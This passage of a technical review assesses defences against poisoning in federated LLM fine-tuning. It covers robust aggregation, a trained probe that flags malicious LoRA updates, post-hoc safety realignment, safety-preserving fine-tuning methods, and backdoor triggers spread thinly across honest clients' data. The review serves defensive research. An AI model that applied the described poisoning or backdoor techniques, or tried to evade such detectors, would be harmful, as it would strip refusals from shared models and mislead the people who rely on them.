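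On Llama3.1-8B, the same seven rules barely helped. The best result was Multi-Krum's increase from 14.81% to 20.58% with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. DnC reached 16.92% with the same datasets, but with WildChat and BeaverTails it scored 6.35%, slightly below the 7.88% for plain averaging.

Part of the reason may be that Qwen2.5-7B's safety improves more than Llama3.1-8B's when a rule removes some of the attackers. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails and no defence, Qwen2.5-7B was about 23 points safer when 20% of clients were malicious than when 30% were, while Llama3.1-8B was only 6 points safer. The best rules improved each model's safety by about as much as this reduction in attackers did. A rule that cut the attackers' weight by a third could therefore look effective on Qwen2.5-7B and useless on Llama3.1-8B.

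But this doesn't explain the WildChat results, where DnC did much better than a one-third cut would on Qwen2.5-7B but worse on Llama3.1-8B. The malicious updates may have been easier to find on Qwen2.5-7B. If that model had already learned to refuse, as its high safety without attackers suggests, harmful answers would have produced large gradients at first, while honest clients' data would have changed it little. Every client's data changes a model that has only been pretrained a lot, so the attackers' updates stand out less. Tao and colleagues could test this by reporting how often each rule removed an attacker.

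### When to use these rules

The rules help when the attack changes the updates more than differences between honest clients do. This is most likely when all honest clients work on one task and the starting model already refuses harmful requests, although DnC failed with mathematics problems under those conditions. Among the rules tested, clipped clustering has the best record with a single task, but only one study has tested it against this attack, on one model.

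A server can also draw more clients per round. With 15 updates, Krum's guarantee covers up to six attackers if the honest updates are similar enough. None of the three studies varied only the number of clients per round, so we don't know how much safety this would add. It may add little in a federation with several tasks, since including all 15 clients in every round didn't help when medicine and mathematics were mixed.

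The server can't inspect the data to find out which case it is in. In the WildChat runs without attackers, using a robust rule caused little loss of safety or helpfulness, but in the mathematics federation DnC made the attack far more successful. An operator who uses one of these rules therefore still needs to test the global model on harmful requests and compare it with a model trained by plain averaging.

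## Can a trained detector recognise malicious updates?

A detector trained on labelled examples can recognise nearly all malicious updates when the attack resembles those examples. In tests in *Safe-FedLLM*, the best such detector kept the global model about as safe as it would have been without attackers. It did less well when other researchers tested it on a series of changing tasks.

### How the detector works

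Before the federation starts, Tao and colleagues train a small classifier, which they call a probe. They simulate ten rounds of federated training in which half the clients are malicious, and label the resulting updates as honest or malicious.

The probe looks at only part of an update. It takes the LoRA $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, subtracts the values they had at the start of the client's local training, and puts the differences into one long vector $x$. Dividing $x$ by its length gives $\tilde{x}$, so only the direction of the change matters. The probe then computes the probability that the update is malicious:

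$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c), \qquad \tilde{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This is logistic regression, where $a$ is a learned vector with one weight for each entry of $x$, and $c$ is a learned constant. The probe flags an update if $s$ is at least 0.8. For Llama3.1-8B, the reported 3.41 million trainable parameters are consistent with applying LoRA to two attention matrices in each layer. If so, $x$ has 40,960 entries, about 1.2% of the update.

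The researchers tested three ways of turning these scores into a security factor $w$ between 0 and 1:

- The client version scores the finished update and averages the result over all the rounds in which the client has taken part.
- The step version scores the changes after each of the ten local training steps. The factor is the share of steps that look honest, with earlier rounds counting for slightly less.
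- In the shadow version, each client also trains a second set of LoRA matrices, used only for detection and kept separate from the global model. If the probe flags a fraction $\rho$ of the steps in this second training run, the factor is $(1-\rho)^7$.

The server then multiplies each client's usual FedAvg weight by its factor:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k w_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j w_j}\, \Delta_k$$

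Suppose three clients with 500 examples each take part in a round of the shadow version, and their updates change some parameter by 2, 4 and −6:

| Client | Steps flagged | Factor | Share of the average | Change to the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0 of 10 | 1 | 67.6% | 2 |
| B, honest | 1 of 10 | 0.478 | 32.4% | 4 |
| C, malicious | 9 of 10 | 0.0000001 | Almost 0% | −6 |

Plain averaging would leave the parameter unchanged, because the three values add up to zero. The weighted average is 0.676 × 2 + 0.324 × 4 ≈ 2.6, so the attacker has almost no effect. But a single false alarm more than halves client B's factor.

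Because the formula divides by the sum of the weighted factors, if a round's only clients were three attackers with equally tiny factors, each would still contribute a third of the average. The server therefore skips the round and leaves the global model unchanged if the mean factor is below 0.2. In the example, the mean is 0.49, so the round goes ahead.

The client version is more lenient. Even when the probe is certain that an update is malicious, the formula still gives that update a factor of 0.13. An attacker in a round with two clearly honest clients would account for about 6% of the average, and two attackers in a round with one honest client would together account for 21%.

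### How many attackers it finds

On Llama3.1-8B with 30% of clients malicious, the detection rates over the four combinations of honest and attack data were as follows:

| Version | Malicious updates or steps flagged | Honest updates or steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 98–100% | 4.75–11.75% |
| Client | 100% | 2.5–7.5% |
| Shadow | 100% | 0% |

When half the clients were malicious, the client version wrongly flagged up to 17% of honest updates. The shadow version still raised no false alarms and found more than 99% of malicious steps.

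These rates probably describe only the early rounds. The client version's figures at 30% are consistent with a test on 40 honest and 20 malicious updates, and three clients per round would send that total of 60 in 20 rounds. Tao and colleagues report that the precision of the step and client versions (the share of their alarms that are correct) declines as the global model changes. In both versions, the server therefore stops revising the factors after round 20 and uses the last values for the remaining 80 rounds.

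### How much safety it preserves

The next table gives MD-Judge safety rates when 30% of clients are malicious. Each column heading lists the honest data first. The table includes DnC for comparison because it was one of the best robust aggregation rules on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model and method | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
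| Llama3.1-8B, no attack | 75.77% | 75.77% | 53.85% | 52.69% |
| Llama3.1-8B, DnC | 16.92% | 14.81% | 6.35% | 5.00% |
| Llama3.1-8B, step | 76.35% | 74.42% | 52.50% | 52.50% |
| Llama3.1-8B, client | 65.96% | 78.08% | 54.81% | 55.77% |
| Llama3.1-8B, shadow | 77.12% | 79.04% | 51.35% | 51.35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no attack | 96.15% | 96.73% | 95.00% | 95.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DnC | 67.12% | 63.27% | 64.62% | 60.58% |
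| Qwen2.5-7B, step | 58.46% | 92.12% | 72.12% | 95.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, client | 56.73% | 73.27% | 75.77% | 95.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shadow | 96.92% | 96.35% | 95.96% | 96.35% |

On Llama3.1-8B, where robust aggregation barely helped, all three versions restored most or all of the lost safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, only the shadow version did so every time. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the step and client versions did worse than DnC, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME.

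The study gives no detection rates for Qwen2.5-7B, so we can't tell whether the probe missed attackers or flagged honest clients. The shadow version's success suggests the probe could separate the two kinds of data on this model when it inspected training that was independent of the global model. The other two versions may have failed because the global model had changed too much.

Detecting the attackers doesn't make up for a shortage of honest data. When half the clients were malicious and the honest data came from WildChat, the shadow version found almost every malicious step, but its safety rates on Llama3.1-8B were still only 41.54% and 36.73%, compared with about 53% without attackers. Only five honest clients were left, so the model had half as many honest examples to learn from. With LMSYS-Chat, however, the same reduction had almost no effect.

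Helpfulness mostly stayed the same. The exception was the step version on Llama3.1-8B with WildChat and BeaverTails, which scored 3.02 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 4.17 without an attack, and close to 3 at every share of attackers tested. All three versions increased training time by only about 3%, but the shadow version doubled the number of trainable parameters, and its reported GPU memory use rose from 20.62 to 41.24 GB.

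### Why similarity alone did not reveal the attackers

These detection rates can be consistent with the results of Ye and colleagues, who found no clusters when they used cosine similarity to compare updates from honest and malicious clients. Cosine similarity compares whole updates, whereas a trained probe can rely on just the differences that matter for its task.

In the earlier example, each update had length 1, and its refusal component made up 2% of the squared length. This component had opposite signs for honest and malicious clients, which barely affected the overall similarity of their updates. A probe that has learned the refusal direction measures only each update's component along it, which is $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$ for an honest client and −0.14 for an attacker.

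The part of each update that is specific to one client makes up 68% of the squared length. If it is spread evenly over 40,960 entries, its standard deviation along the refusal direction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68}{40{,}960}} \approx 0.004$$

The gap of 0.28 between honest and malicious updates is about 70 times as large. Real updates vary much more in some directions than in others, so the gap will be less clear in practice. Still, two groups that are almost indistinguishable by overall similarity can be easy to separate along one direction, once a detector has learned that direction from labelled examples.

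Labels can also make separation look easier than it is. Ten rounds with three clients and ten steps each would give about 300 training examples. With 40,960 entries per example, a linear classifier can almost always separate that many examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. A plot drawn using the labels is therefore weak evidence. The detection rates are better evidence because they come from training data that the probe had not seen.

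The studies also differ in which updates they examined. Ye and colleagues looked at the last round of a federation whose honest clients held three different datasets. Each federation in *Safe-FedLLM* had one honest dataset, and the detection rates seem to come from the first fifth of training.

### What might the probe be recognising?

Tao and colleagues trained the probe on updates from the same datasets that the federation would use, excluding only the particular samples. The harmful answers in these datasets differ from the answers in LMSYS-Chat and WildChat in topic, style and length, and the probe may have learned some of these differences instead of learning to recognise harmful answers.

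Researchers could check this by training the probe on updates from BeaverTails and testing it on attackers who use generated data. They could also give an honest client harmful requests with safe answers, to see whether the probe flags the client's updates because of their topic. The study reports neither test, so its detection rates apply to a server that already knows roughly what the attackers' data looks like.

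The probe also depends on how LoRA starts. If $W$ is the weight matrix that LoRA modifies, the gradient for $B$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\,A^\top$$

Two clients with identical data but different random $A$ matrices would therefore change $B$ in different ways, and a direction learned from one would be of little use on the other. Tao and colleagues require the federation to start from the same initial values as the probe's training, and say this may be hard to guarantee in practice. A server that sends out the first LoRA matrices could choose them itself. But $A$ also changes during training, which may be one reason the probe becomes less reliable in later rounds.

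They also warn that a probe trained for one model may work poorly on another, even with identical training data. A server that switches to a new base model would have to simulate the attack again and train a new probe.

Only the client version works with the update that the server already receives. The step version needs information from inside the client's local training, and the shadow version needs the client to do a second training run that contributes nothing to the global model. Relying on clients for this is consistent with the assumption that attackers change only their data and follow the protocol, but the most accurate version also requires the most trust in clients.

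### Results on changing tasks

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, tested all three versions in a federation that trained on one task after another. They used Llama-3.1-8B with three malicious clients among ten, and the server drew three clients per round, as in the original tests. Each task lasted 100 rounds and covered a different area of safety, such as physical safety, privacy, deception or digital security. The table gives the average MD-Judge safety rate over all the tasks trained so far:

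| Method | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 41.26% | 59.44% | 42.89% | 52.62% |
| FLAME | 59.21% | 69.00% | 48.87% | 58.27% |
| Step | 85.31% | 93.48% | 53.14% | 93.65% |
| Client | 57.58% | 71.68% | 47.48% | 74.94% |
| Shadow | 48.25% | 95.11% | 83.37% | 95.34% |
| Safe-FCL | 92.31% | 96.62% | 87.57% | 95.98% |

The shadow version, which had been almost perfect in its developers' own tests, was only 7 points safer than plain averaging after the first task and did worse than FLAME. The step version's safety score fell 40 points on the third task and recovered on the fourth. Every method, including plain averaging, lost safety on the third task, so the task itself was probably part of the cause. Ma and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing a competing method. Even so, their results give good reason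 to doubt that near-perfect detection on familiar datasets carries over to new ones.

They retrain their own detector on labelled updates before each task. To stop it from forgetting earlier attacks, they remove the part of each change to the detector that lies along directions important for previous tasks. The server also compares each part of an update with past updates and gives less weight to the parts that differ, but only if the client already looks suspicious.

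This method was the safest after every task, although it ended only 0.64 points ahead of the shadow version. It still needs examples of each new attack in advance, and it scores local training runs that are separate from the updates the server combines.

### Detectors that need no labelled attacks

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, look for agreement between attackers. They argue that malicious clients share a goal and so send similar updates, while honest clients' updates vary more. FoolsGold uses a similar idea, but FedGraph examines how all the clients are connected:

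1. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8.
2. For each client, it counts the links, measures how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, and measures how close it is to the rest.
3. It groups clients by these three numbers, looking for a group that contains more than half of them, and gives no weight to clients outside it.

All five attacks tested are backdoors with triggers, but the trigger made little difference in the runs where attackers trained the model to answer harmful requests. With plain averaging, the attack success rate on a LLaMA model was 40–47% without the trigger and 43–57% with it, so the result was close to a safety attack that needs no trigger. FedGraph reduced the rate without the trigger to at most 1% on LLaMA and Qwen models and at most 14.4% on Mistral.

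This is promising, but the conditions were easier than in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. The only clean example that Chen and colleagues print for this task pairs a harmful request with a refusal. If the honest clients' data consisted mainly of such examples, it conflicted directly with the attackers' data. The attackers also enlarged their updates by a factor of 1.2, which makes this model poisoning, and all ten clients took part in every round. With three clients per round, attackers would sometimes form the majority group, which FedGraph treats as honest.

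The reported detection rate of 95.5%, with 2.33% of honest updates wrongly flagged, comes from a different task, in which a trigger makes the model insult the user. Attackers on that task train towards nearly the same output, so their updates should be unusually similar. Attackers who train on harmful answers to many different requests may send less similar updates, and Ye and colleagues saw no cluster among the updates from their four attackers.

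When honest data varied most between clients, FedGraph's average detection rate was 85%, and for one attack it was 56%. The models in these federations may also have been poor language models. The one trained with plain averaging had a perplexity of about 256,000 on ordinary text, worse than choosing every token at random.

Other recent detectors address related problems. *FedLNS* compares changes in a model's normalisation layers with those from earlier rounds, and needs no labels. The attackers in *FedLNS* replace the correct next tokens with wrong ones, which damages the model's predictions in general, whereas a safety attacker's text is fluent. The method also requires clients to train the normalisation layers, which LoRA usually leaves frozen.

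Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, inspect finished LoRA adapters that people share online. They summarise the combined weight change, $BA$, in four attention matrices with 20 numbers and apply logistic regression. The classifier separated backdoored from clean adapters with 100% accuracy on unseen adapters for three small models. Summaries of $BA$ might depend less on LoRA's random starting values than the $B$ matrices do, so this approach could be worth testing in a federation. The researchers didn't test updates from single rounds or safety attacks without triggers.

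Real attackers may adapt to a detector once they know about it. *FedLNS* explicitly excludes this case, and *Safe-FedLLM* reports no test of it.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

All these federated detectors assume that the server can examine each client's update separately. Many federations may not want to allow this, because updates can leak private information. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any individual one.

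In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A, B and C want to send 2, 4 and −1. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 5:

| Client | True value | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 7 + 3 = 12 |
| B | 4 | 4 − 7 + 5 = 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 − 3 − 5 = −9 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 |

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. But the server can't infer C's true value from the −9, and a probe applied to that number would be scoring random noise. The server also can't compare clients or remove one from the sum, so this form of secure aggregation is incompatible with Krum, DnC and the other rules that need individual updates.

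An operator must therefore choose between hiding updates from the server and inspecting them for attacks. With secure aggregation, the server can still test the global model on harmful requests and train it further, because both require only the combined result.

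## Can the server repair the model after training?

A server can train the finished global model on safe examples to restore most of the safety that an attack removed. In one test by Ye and colleagues, this raised the MD-Judge safety rate from 25.96% to 84.23%, above the 66.15% for a federation without attackers. The server doesn't need to find the attackers or inspect individual updates. It is less clear how much ability the model loses and whether hidden harmful behaviour survives.

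### How post-hoc realignment works

After the last round, the server fine-tunes the global model's LoRA matrices for 500 steps on a mix of 1,000 aligned and normal examples. That is half as many as the 1,000 consecutive steps in the 100 federated rounds, although Ye and colleagues describe it as a few steps. No averaging weakens the effect of these 500 steps.

They compare three sources for the examples, which they call levels:

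- At level 1, the server takes the examples from an existing dataset.
- At level 2, an outside model writes them. The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct.
- At level 3, the attacked global model writes them itself.

At levels 2 and 3, the model writes harmful requests, then answers each one with a prompt that warns it the request is dangerous and tells it to answer safely. The server pairs each safe answer with the original request and leaves out the warning, so the global model learns to answer safely without being warned. For the normal data, the model writes everyday questions, such as how to convert dollars to euros, and answers them directly.

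An attacked model can write its own safety data. This may be because the attack mainly breaks the connection between recognising harm and refusing, in which case a warning could be enough to bring back the refusal. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The normal data is meant to keep the model helpful. If every training example were a refusal, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything, because nothing in the data would teach it when to answer. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* raises another concern about training on safety data alone. The model may forget what it learned from the clients, because the server doesn't have their data.

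### How much safety comes back

The next table gives MD-Judge safety rates for Llama2-7B when three of the ten clients are malicious. First-turn MT-Bench scores are in brackets. Each column heading lists the honest data first, then the attackers' data.

| Model | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.15% (4.19) | 66.15% (4.19) | 43.27% (4.75) | 43.27% (4.75) |
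| Attacked, no repair | 25.96% (4.14) | 11.35% (4.19) | 12.31% (4.54) | 5.78% (4.40) |
| Level 1, existing dataset | 44.23% (4.11) | 34.32% (4.19) | 17.50% (4.85) | 13.27% (4.61) |
| Level 2, outside model | 84.23% (4.23) | 83.08% (4.18) | 82.12% (4.33) | 72.50% (4.13) |
| Level 3, attacked model | 72.88% (3.73) | 72.69% (3.89) | 57.69% (4.39) | 62.12% (4.33) |

Levels 2 and 3 made the model safer than it would have been without an attack, while level 1 restored only part of the safety the attack had removed. Levels 2 and 3 also improved safety far more than any robust aggregation rule in the same experiments.

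Whether the repaired models appear safer than the unattacked ones depends on the judge. By string matching, only one of the eight models repaired at levels 2 and 3 was safer than its unattacked counterpart. The repaired models seem to give more answers that are safe but contain no stock refusal phrase. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, for example, the level 2 model scored 77.31% by string matching, lower than its MD-Judge rate, whereas the unattacked model scored higher by string matching than under MD-Judge. The reward model agreed with MD-Judge on level 2, rating all four repaired models above the unattacked ones. At level 3, it did so only with LMSYS-Chat.

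Level 2 also worked in every other setting that Ye and colleagues tried:

- When the server had already used one of six robust aggregation rules, the repaired models reached MD-Judge rates between 82.31% and 88.08%, about the same as after plain averaging.
- With 30 malicious clients out of 100, the MD-Judge rate rose from 9.42% to 82.12%.
- On Mistral-7B, the string-matching rate rose from 45.77% to 89.04%, close to the 89.81% without an attack.
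- When half of the honest data was code, the MD-Judge rate rose from 7.50% to 87.88%.

Fewer steps may be enough, since Ye and colleagues tried between 100 and 500 steps at level 3 and every choice improved safety. With WildChat and BeaverTails, the MD-Judge rate was at least 41.73% for every number of steps tried, compared with 12.31% without repair. Helpfulness was highest after 400 steps in all four settings.

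### Repairing a model that nobody attacked

Realignment also makes an unattacked model safer, so much of the gain may come from new safety training rather than from reversing the attack. For the unattacked WildChat model, level 2 raised the MD-Judge rate from 43.27% to 74.62% and level 3 to 69.62%. Level 1 gave no gain, with a rate of 41.35%.

These results are a better baseline for the repaired models than the unattacked, unrepaired model is. After level 2 repair, the attacked WildChat models scored 82.12% and 72.50%, close to the unattacked model's 74.62%, so the attack had no clear lasting effect on this test. After level 3 repair, however, the attacked models were still 7 to 12 points less safe than the unattacked one, perhaps because an attacked model writes worse safety data.

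Another federated study found that safety training by the server helps. *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025) applies constitutional AI to the global model, training it on answers that a model has revised to follow written principles. The server does this for only a few iterations to save computation. The paper reports improvements of over 20% on AdvBench from this method and a filter on the clients' data.

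### Did the test favour the repair?

Ye and colleagues used the same generated harmful requests for the attack data and the defence data, changing only the answers. When the attackers used generated data, a level 2 server could therefore train the model to refuse the same requests that the attackers had trained it to answer. A real server would not know those requests, so the results with generated attack data may overstate how well the defence works.

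This objection doesn't apply to the settings where the attackers used BeaverTails, because their requests came from a different source. Level 2 worked at least as well in those settings, reaching 84.23% with LMSYS-Chat and 82.12% with WildChat, so the overlap can't explain the main result.

The test requests may still resemble the repair data, because a model asked to invent harmful requests is likely to write short, direct instructions like those in AdvBench. Ye and colleagues did not test the repaired models on jailbreaks or on a second set of harmful requests, so we don't know how often the repaired models would refuse a disguised request.

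### How much ability does the model lose?

Ye and colleagues report that realignment causes no significant loss of helpfulness, and their scores mostly support this. Without attackers, seven aggregation rules produced WildChat models with MT-Bench scores between 4.36 and 4.75, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 mean little. Most changes after repair were this small. Scores fell further in two cases, from 4.14 to 3.73 at level 3 with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, and from 4.75 to 4.24 when level 2 was applied to the unattacked WildChat model.

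Level 2 may make the global model more helpful than level 3 does, because the global model can learn from normal answers written by a model already tuned to follow instructions. At level 3, the global model trains only on answers of the quality it can already produce. Generated data is no substitute for the clients' data, however. When Ye and colleagues added generated data to training by a single client, the model became safer but less helpful.

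Li, Ngai and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. In their experiment on lasting damage, the clients with safety data brought the attack success rate below 10% within four rounds. But LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct lost up to 3% of its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 20% on the mathematics problems in MetaMathQA.

The federation was training on medicine, so the loss on its target task was the 3%, although the researchers write in their abstract that realignment significantly sacrifices accuracy on that task. The much larger loss was in mathematics, an ability the model had before the federation began. The researchers expected medical training to weaken mathematics somewhat, but the decline became much steeper during realignment.

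Both studies can be right, because they measured different abilities. MT-Bench rates the general quality of answers to varied requests, and a model may still write clear, relevant answers even if it gets the correct number less often. The models also differed in how much ability they could lose. Llama2-7B scored only about four out of ten, while the models used by Li, Ngai and colleagues had already been trained extensively by their developers.

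Ye and colleagues' closest test of task performance is HumanEval, where level 2 repair raised the number of solved problems from 24 to 29 out of 164. This suggests that realignment need not damage a specialised skill, but the evidence is weak because the model solved so few problems in either case.

The repairs differed too. Li, Ngai and colleagues took their safety examples from a collection of harmless conversations, and they don't mention adding medical or mathematical examples. They also used a much higher learning rate than Ye and colleagues used in federated training. Either difference could explain the loss in mathematics. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that a single party could make models safer without reducing their general abilities by training LoRA matrices on refusals alone. If this also holds after a federated attack, the high learning rate may explain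 more of the loss than the lack of general data.

A useful experiment would be to repeat the realignment by Li, Ngai and colleagues at several learning rates, with and without normal data, and measure accuracy in both medicine and mathematics.

### What the repair may leave behind

A realigned model may refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a painkiller. Neither study tested such requests, and a general helpfulness test may contain too few of them to reveal the problem. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* kept safety examples to 3% of each client's data to avoid this over-refusal. The server could measure it by testing the model on such requests before and after the repair.

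Hidden triggers are a more serious gap because the server doesn't know an attacker's trigger, so its repair data contains only requests without it. In centralised experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues, a backdoor worked even with as many refusals of requests without the trigger as poisoned examples.

Those refusals were mixed in with the poisoned data, whereas a server's repair comes after training and might weaken the backdoor. Neither study of realignment in federated learning tested whether it does.

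The repair may also not last. If the federation continues after realignment, any remaining attackers can poison the model again, and Li, Ngai and colleagues found that both attack and repair take fewer than five rounds. Ye and colleagues recommend realignment as the last step before release, which avoids this problem. But a company that receives the released model may fine-tune it on its own data, and even harmless data can weaken refusals. Neither group fine-tuned a repaired model to see how quickly it became unsafe again.

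### Protecting safety during training

Researchers have developed other defences for ordinary fine-tuning, where one party trains the model on data that may contain harmful examples. A federation could adopt some of them, but none of the tests described below used federated training.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between training on the user's data and training on safety data. They found that this becomes unstable when the safety phases are too short, so they added a penalty for moving too far in either phase. While the model trains on the user's data, the loss becomes

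$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of parameters at the end of the last safety phase and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a federation, the server could take a few steps on safety data after each round, which would be like spreading the repair over the whole of training. It would need no cooperation from clients.

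The Lisa defence slows the damage but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful pairs. With Lisa, the attack success rate was 12.0% after five passes through the data, 26.5% after ten and 55.8% after 20. Without a defence, it was 95.5% after five.

Their own method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, corrects each training step. It computes a task gradient and a safety gradient, which comes from a single refusal example. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the main directions of the safety gradient. Suppose a model's first parameter affects only the task and its second affects only refusal. A step of (3, −2) would weaken refusal, so the method changes it to (3, 0). It leaves a step of (3, 1) unchanged.

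After five passes through the harmful pairs, this method held the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 1.9%, compared with 1.5% before training. When trained on school mathematics, the model reached 84.7% accuracy with the defence and 84.9% without it. The method preserves existing refusals, so it suits a federation that starts from a chat model. Clients could use it during local training, but an attacker who breaks the protocol would skip it. The server could instead correct the averaged update once per round, though this would be less precise than correcting every step.

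Entesari and Fazlyab limit the number of safety examples on which the model gets worse. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the increase in the loss on safety example $i$ since the start of fine-tuning, they require

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the increase exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The experiments used a $\tau$ of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 5%. A limit on the average increase would be weaker. If the loss rises by 0.9 on ten of 100 examples and doesn't change on the rest, the average increase is only 0.09, but the model has become much worse on a tenth of the examples. In practice, the method replaces the indicator with a function that has a usable gradient, then makes the smallest change to each training step that keeps the model within the limit.

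They compared this method with others on Qwen-3.5-4B. The training data contained 500 harmful pairs and 500 mathematics problems:

| Method | Harmful answers | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| No defence | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Lisa | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Limit on worse examples | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The limit kept the model about as safe as before, but the model learned much less mathematics than without a defence. Accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points over the three runs, so even the gain from 17.0% to 26.7% is uncertain. On an easier task, classifying film reviews, the method kept harmful answers at 34.0% and lost less than two points of accuracy. The method needs a separate safety dataset and roughly doubles the time per step.

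SafeLoRA would be the easiest of these methods for a server to adopt, because it changes the finished LoRA update and needs no training data. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains, the server subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to find the directions associated with safety. It then projects the LoRA update onto those directions wherever the projection would differ enough from the original update. The table shows the risk of this method, since the model stayed as safe as it was before training on the mathematics problems but became slightly worse at mathematics.

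A server can also strengthen the model before the federation starts. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes defences that do this without access to the later training data or changes to how clients train. One of them, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to stay safe when later training shifts them. The evidence for it conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that Vaccine reduced the attack success rate from 97.4% to 27.4%. In the film-review test by Entesari and Fazlyab, however, the model gave harmful answers to 68.8% of requests with Vaccine and 54.6% without a defence.

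## What if the poisoned data sits with honest clients?

Honest clients can poison the global model if they train on data that someone else has contaminated. Defences that look for a few suspicious clients are then less useful, because most or all clients may hold some bad examples. An honest client can filter its own data before training. In *FedDetox*, this kept a small model's attack success rate on direct harmful requests at 14.0%, compared with 30.8% without the filter.

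### How bad examples reach honest clients

Few clients write all their own instruction data. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) list third-party datasets, crowdsourcing and conversations that companies collect from users as other sources. Strangers can contribute to all of these. The researchers cite earlier work that puts the cost of planting data at no more than $100. Their example of unverified third-party data is WildChat, which Ye and colleagues used as honest data.

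An attacker who plants poisoned data for honest clients to collect never joins the federation. The attacker can't control the training or choose which clients pick up the examples, but may reach many clients at once. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that far more clients may be vulnerable to data poisoning than to manipulation of their updates.

Data poisoning can happen without an attacker. *FedDetox* describes unintended data poisoning, in which a client's chat logs, emails or web pages contain hate speech or harmful instructions.

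Robust aggregation rules are designed for a setting where each client is either honest or malicious and the honest ones send clean updates. But an honest client with contaminated data follows the protocol and still sends a partly poisoned update. If every client has contaminated data, there is no clean majority to compare updates against. Rejecting a client's whole update also wastes its good examples, which may be 90% or more of its data.

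### Backdoors from thinly spread data

Zhao, Hu and Liu tested this case with ten clients that all followed the protocol. The clients tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B with LoRA for 100 rounds on trivia questions divided evenly among them. Some training examples paired a backdoor trigger, either a meaningless token or the ordinary word "Firstly", with a planted output.

When 10% of the data was poisoned and spread across all the clients, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. The rate was above 70% with 2% of the data poisoned, and it levelled off near 95% once about 6% was poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

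The attack was much weaker when few clients held poisoned data. With 10% of each affected client's data poisoned, the success rate was below 1% with one affected client and above 60% with four. But the total share of poisoned data also rose, from 1% with one affected client to 4% with four.

Spreading the poison may itself help the attack, since 2% spread over all ten clients did about as well as 4% held by four. This may be because a client with many poisoned examples learns the backdoor early in local training, after which the remaining examples produce small gradients. The researchers did not test this explanation.

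This study measured planted outputs and did not test any model on harmful requests, so we can't conclude that 2% of unaligned data would remove a model's safety. A single planted output is probably easier to learn than varied answers to many harmful requests, and the clean trivia questions probably did little to counteract it.

### Why scattered updates add up

Zhao and colleagues explain the result with a measure they call the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR). They first estimate the direction in which the poison pushes the model, by comparing the average update of affected clients with that of clean ones:

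$$\hat{v} = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{affected}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar\Delta_{\text{affected}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

They then split the combined update $\Delta$ into a part along this direction and a remainder, and compare their squared lengths:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \langle \Delta, \hat{v}\rangle\, \hat{v} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \langle \Delta, \hat{v}\rangle\, \hat{v} \rVert^2}$$

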